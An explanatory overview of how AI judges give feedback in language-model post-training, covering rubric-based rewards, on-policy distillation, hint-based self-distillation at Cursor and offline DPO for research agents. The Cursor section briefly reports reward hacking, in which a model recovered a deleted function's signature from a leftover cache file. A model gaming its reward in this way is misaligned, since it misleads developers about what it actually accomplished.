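Fixed preference pairs and the reward models trained on them go out of date, so newer pipelines have an AI model assess the policy's answers as the policy writes them. Google's direct RLAIF did this with a single rating per answer. Two more detailed kinds of feedback have since become common: grading against a *rubric*, which is a checklist for one particular prompt, and *on-policy distillation*, in which a teacher model scores every token the student writes.

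### Grading with a rubric

Lambert describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to tasks where no program can check the answer. A rubric lists what a good answer to a specific prompt must contain, whereas Constitutional AI applied the same few principles to every harmful prompt.

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI built rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts. Given each prompt and a reference answer, a language model wrote the criteria and marked each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The rubrics average 7.5 criteria.

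One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis over the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. Four of the seven criteria are, in short:

| Criterion | Type | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | Essential | 1.0 |
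| Recommends about 150 units | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Doesn't recommend the full dose without a warning | Pitfall | 0.9 |

An AI judge decides whether the answer $y$ meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. On these four criteria, an answer that recommends all 780 units without a warning gets $1.0/3.6\approx 0.28$. One that recommends 150 without explaining why gets $2.9/3.6\approx 0.81$. In a second version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10. This version worked best overall, though it is harder to see where its scores come from.

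During training, the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each prompt and GPT-4o mini graded them. The training algorithm, GRPO, makes an answer more likely if it scores above the average for its prompt. A grader can apply a rubric to any answer, so the rubric stays usable as the policy changes, whereas a preference label applies only to the two answers that someone compared.

### What the rubrics added

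Compared with a policy trained on plain 1-to-10 ratings, the best rubric-trained policy scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The HealthBench result probably overstates the method's benefit, because HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics and GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and testing. GPQA-Diamond, where the gain was much smaller, avoids both problems because it is multiple choice.

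Physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, so Gunjal and colleagues could also compare human and AI authors. They trained policies on 3,500 of its prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| AI judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| AI judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
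| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

AI-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians' when the AI had a reference answer. The 1.1-point difference means little, because rubrics made the same way scored 37.2% in another test. Rubrics the AI wrote without a reference answer did no better than giving the judge the reference answer and no rubric. Much of the benefit therefore comes from telling the judge what a correct answer contains, whether through a rubric or a reference answer.

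The weights mattered less than the choice of criteria. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, also did poorly because it omitted each prompt's specific requirements.

An AI that writes a rubric can copy mistakes from the prompt into it. A chemistry question in the dataset asks about "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers". One criterion in its rubric is that the answer explains how immulcifiers work, so a policy that pointed out the error might lose points.

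### Rubrics for preference pairs

Rubrics can also supply labels for DPO. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from the model they were about to train, using questions about images. An AI judge graded each answer three times against a rubric, and the team paired answers that met the essential criteria with answers that clearly failed some of them. For comparison, they also built pairs from the same model's answers using only the final outcome.

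The model averaged 81.14 on three tests before training, 82.69 after training on the rubric pairs and 75.82 after training on the outcome pairs. The policy wrote the answers in both cases, so on-policy data can make a model considerably worse if the labels are too crude. One reason outcome labels can be too crude, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), is that a correct final answer may rest on bad reasoning. Rubrics can also penalize the reasoning.

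### Where people still take part

In these pipelines people rarely compare two answers, but they still help decide what the judge looks for. For *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026), AI models read records of coding agents at work and proposed behaviours that separated successes from failures. Domain experts then merged overlapping categories, split ones that were too broad and tightened the definitions, ending with 24 categories. Yu and colleagues based their rubrics on human annotations when they trusted the annotations. Otherwise, they withheld the original answers from the AI that wrote the rubrics so that bad answers wouldn't mislead it.

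People also write prompts, which determine what subjects the policy is trained on, regardless of who or what grades the answers. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* lists prompts and very difficult tasks as the other main uses of human data today.

### A score for every token

A rubric still gives one reward for a whole answer, which may be thousands of tokens long. If the reward is low, the policy doesn't learn which step went wrong. On-policy distillation gives feedback on each step. The student writes an answer, and at every token the teacher's probabilities show what the teacher would have written next, given the student's text so far. Training minimizes

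$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\ y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $y_{<t}$ is everything the student wrote before token $t$. This is the KL penalty from RLHF with a teacher in place of the reference model, and here it is the whole objective. In practice, developers estimate it from the token the student actually chose, which gets the score

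$$\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

If the student gave a token a 40% chance and the teacher gives it 4%, the score is about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the probabilities are reversed, the score is about +2.3.

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) gives an example in which a student model is asked how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan. The student treats the question as arithmetic and gets it wrong. The teacher's scores penalize the tokens where the student's reasoning starts to go wrong, but not the wrong final answer, because the teacher would be likely to give the same answer after that reasoning. A token's score depends on how likely the teacher would be to write it, which isn't always the same as whether it is correct.

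### Why the student writes the answers

SFT on a teacher's answers also gives feedback on every token, but only in contexts the teacher produces. Once the student makes a mistake the teacher wouldn't make, it has to continue from text unlike anything in its training, which makes further mistakes more likely.

Research on imitation learning, in which a machine learns a task by copying an expert, has put numbers on this problem. Suppose the student errs on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of steps as long as it stays in situations the expert would reach. In the worst case, its first error takes it somewhere unfamiliar and every later step is wrong too. An error at step $t$ of $L$ then costs $L-t+1$ steps, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

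$$\sum_{t=1}^{L}\varepsilon\,(L-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

which grows with the square of $L$. Now suppose the expert also corrects the student in the situations that its own mistakes lead to, until its error rate is $\varepsilon$ there as well. The expected number is then only $\varepsilon L$. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 0.1 wrong steps, compared with up to about five.

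Lambert calls this an analogy for language models, because the proof counts steps on which the student's action differs from the expert's, while distillation compares two probability distributions. A student can choose a different word from the teacher without making a mistake. The proof also depends on an expert who knows what to do in every situation, but a teacher that has to continue a student's muddled reasoning may itself be working from unfamiliar input.

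The teacher also can't reward a good approach that the student never produces. Developers therefore usually start with SFT on the teacher's answers and then switch to the student's own. The same order worked best for Zephyr in Sun and colleagues' DPO experiments.

### Costs and scores

Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models in this order. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter model after SFT on teachers' answers. The comparison used only mathematics and code prompts.

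| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better scores with a tenth of the computing time. But the student wrote the answers in both cases, so the comparison shows the value of a strong teacher's detailed feedback, not of on-policy data. Distillation also requires an already trained teacher, and the teachers here, the larger Qwen3 models, had gone through reinforcement learning.

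Yang and colleagues add that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve. Its chance of solving an AIME problem at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3% on the 2024 test and from 83.3% to 86.7% on the 2025 test, while reinforcement learning left both unchanged. Each test has 30 problems, so each rise amounts to one more problem.

Thinking Machines' comparison of on-policy and off-policy distillation bears more directly on who should write the answers. SFT on 400,000 answers from another model brought Qwen3-8B-Base to 60% on AIME 2024, and on-policy distillation with about 77,000 further prompts raised it to 70%. The company estimates that reaching 70% with SFT alone would take about two million prompts and nine times as much computation, or 30 times as much if the teacher still has to write the answers.

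However, the two-million-prompt figure for SFT is extrapolated from the first 400,000 prompts, so the actual compute saving could be larger or smaller. The two methods also used different teachers. QwQ-32B wrote the SFT answers, while the on-policy teacher was Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's finished version of the base model the student started from. A teacher that close to the student may be unusually easy to learn from. The experiment is good evidence that on-policy distillation takes less compute than SFT, but the exact ratio is uncertain.

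Later results are more mixed. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a small student learning logic puzzles improved at first, collapsed midway through training, and still performed worse than its teacher after recovering. The blog post *On Policy Distillation* (2026) summarizes a paper that found the token-by-token signal brittle over long outputs. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues write that it is still unclear when the signal helps and when it hurts.

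On-policy distillation also works best within one developer's family of models, because comparing probabilities token by token normally requires the teacher and the student to divide text into the same tokens. Alibaba used it again for the small models described in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten teachers, each specialized in one field.

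### A model that teaches itself with a hint

A developer without a stronger teacher can use the same model as the teacher by giving it extra information. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026) describes how the company did this for its coding model, which it built on the open model Kimi K2.5.

A coding session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the model calls a nonexistent tool partway through, gets an error message and still finishes the task, the final reward hardly reflects the mistake. Cursor inserts a hint just before the mistake, such as a list of the available tools. With the hint, the model gives the nonexistent tool a low probability and a valid one a higher probability. Cursor then trains the model without the hint to match those probabilities on that turn only, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues on the whole session. Lambert adds that an AI judge finds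 the mistakes by checking sessions against a list of common bugs, which works much like a rubric.

Cursor reports no version trained without the hints, and it also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous model, so outsiders can't tell how much the hints contributed. Some of those tasks showed that a model can exploit rewards computed by programs. In one case, the model was asked to rebuild a deleted feature, and it found a leftover cache file and recovered a function's signature from it.

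### OffSeeker: sampling once, then training offline

Scoring every new answer is slow and expensive when it requires web searches. *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tried reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter research agent, a model that answers hard questions through many rounds of searching. Fifty training steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes.

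The team therefore sampled from the policy only once, so the data was fully on-policy only at the start of DPO training. After SFT on 33,000 research sessions generated with proprietary models, the agent attempted each task several times and an AI judge scored the attempts. The team paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, kept the pairs whose scores differed, and ran DPO on the roughly 21,000 pairs that remained.

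| Test | After SFT | After DPO | WebExplorer-8B (online RL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp (Chinese) | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp (English) | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

DPO improved all of OffSeeker's scores, by 2.2 points on average, but most of the agent's gains had already come from SFT. WebExplorer, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning, scores higher than OffSeeker on three of the six tests. The two agents also learned from different data, so we can't tell from the table whether online training would have improved OffSeeker further. The benefit of reinforcement learning seems to vary a great deal among the other agents that Zhou and colleagues list. On the English BrowseComp, it raised the 30-billion-parameter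 WebSailor-v2 from 24.4 to 35.3, but DeepDive-9B only from 5.6 to 6.3.

The team puts the search cost of its training at zero, which is true for anyone who downloads the finished pairs, but collecting those pairs also required web searches. A developer who reuses them for a different model avoids that cost but trains on off-policy data.

### What developers disclose about human labels

Yang and colleagues at Alibaba describe a late stage of reinforcement learning for Qwen3 that covered more than 20 kinds of task. The rewards came from three sources: fixed rules, an AI judge that compared answers with a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preference data. Meta published the size of every weekly batch of human comparisons for Llama 2, but Yang and colleagues don't say how many they used or how much of the training relied on them. The smaller Qwen3 models skipped this stage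 and learned from the larger ones, so any influence from human preferences came through the larger models.

OffSeeker's preference labels all came from an AI judge. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a DeepLearning.AI article, lists Composer 2.5's additional pretraining and fine-tuning data as undisclosed.

Lambert writes that the exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. As of 2026, no developer has released an open model with all its human preference data and an account of how that data was collected. Lambert suggests that large companies may get more value from the prompts in such data, and from what users' behaviour reveals, than from the labels.

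A published percentage split between human and AI feedback would also be less informative than it was for Llama 2. When physicians write a rubric and an AI judge uses it to grade 16 answers, all 16 scores count as AI feedback, even though the physicians chose the grading criteria.
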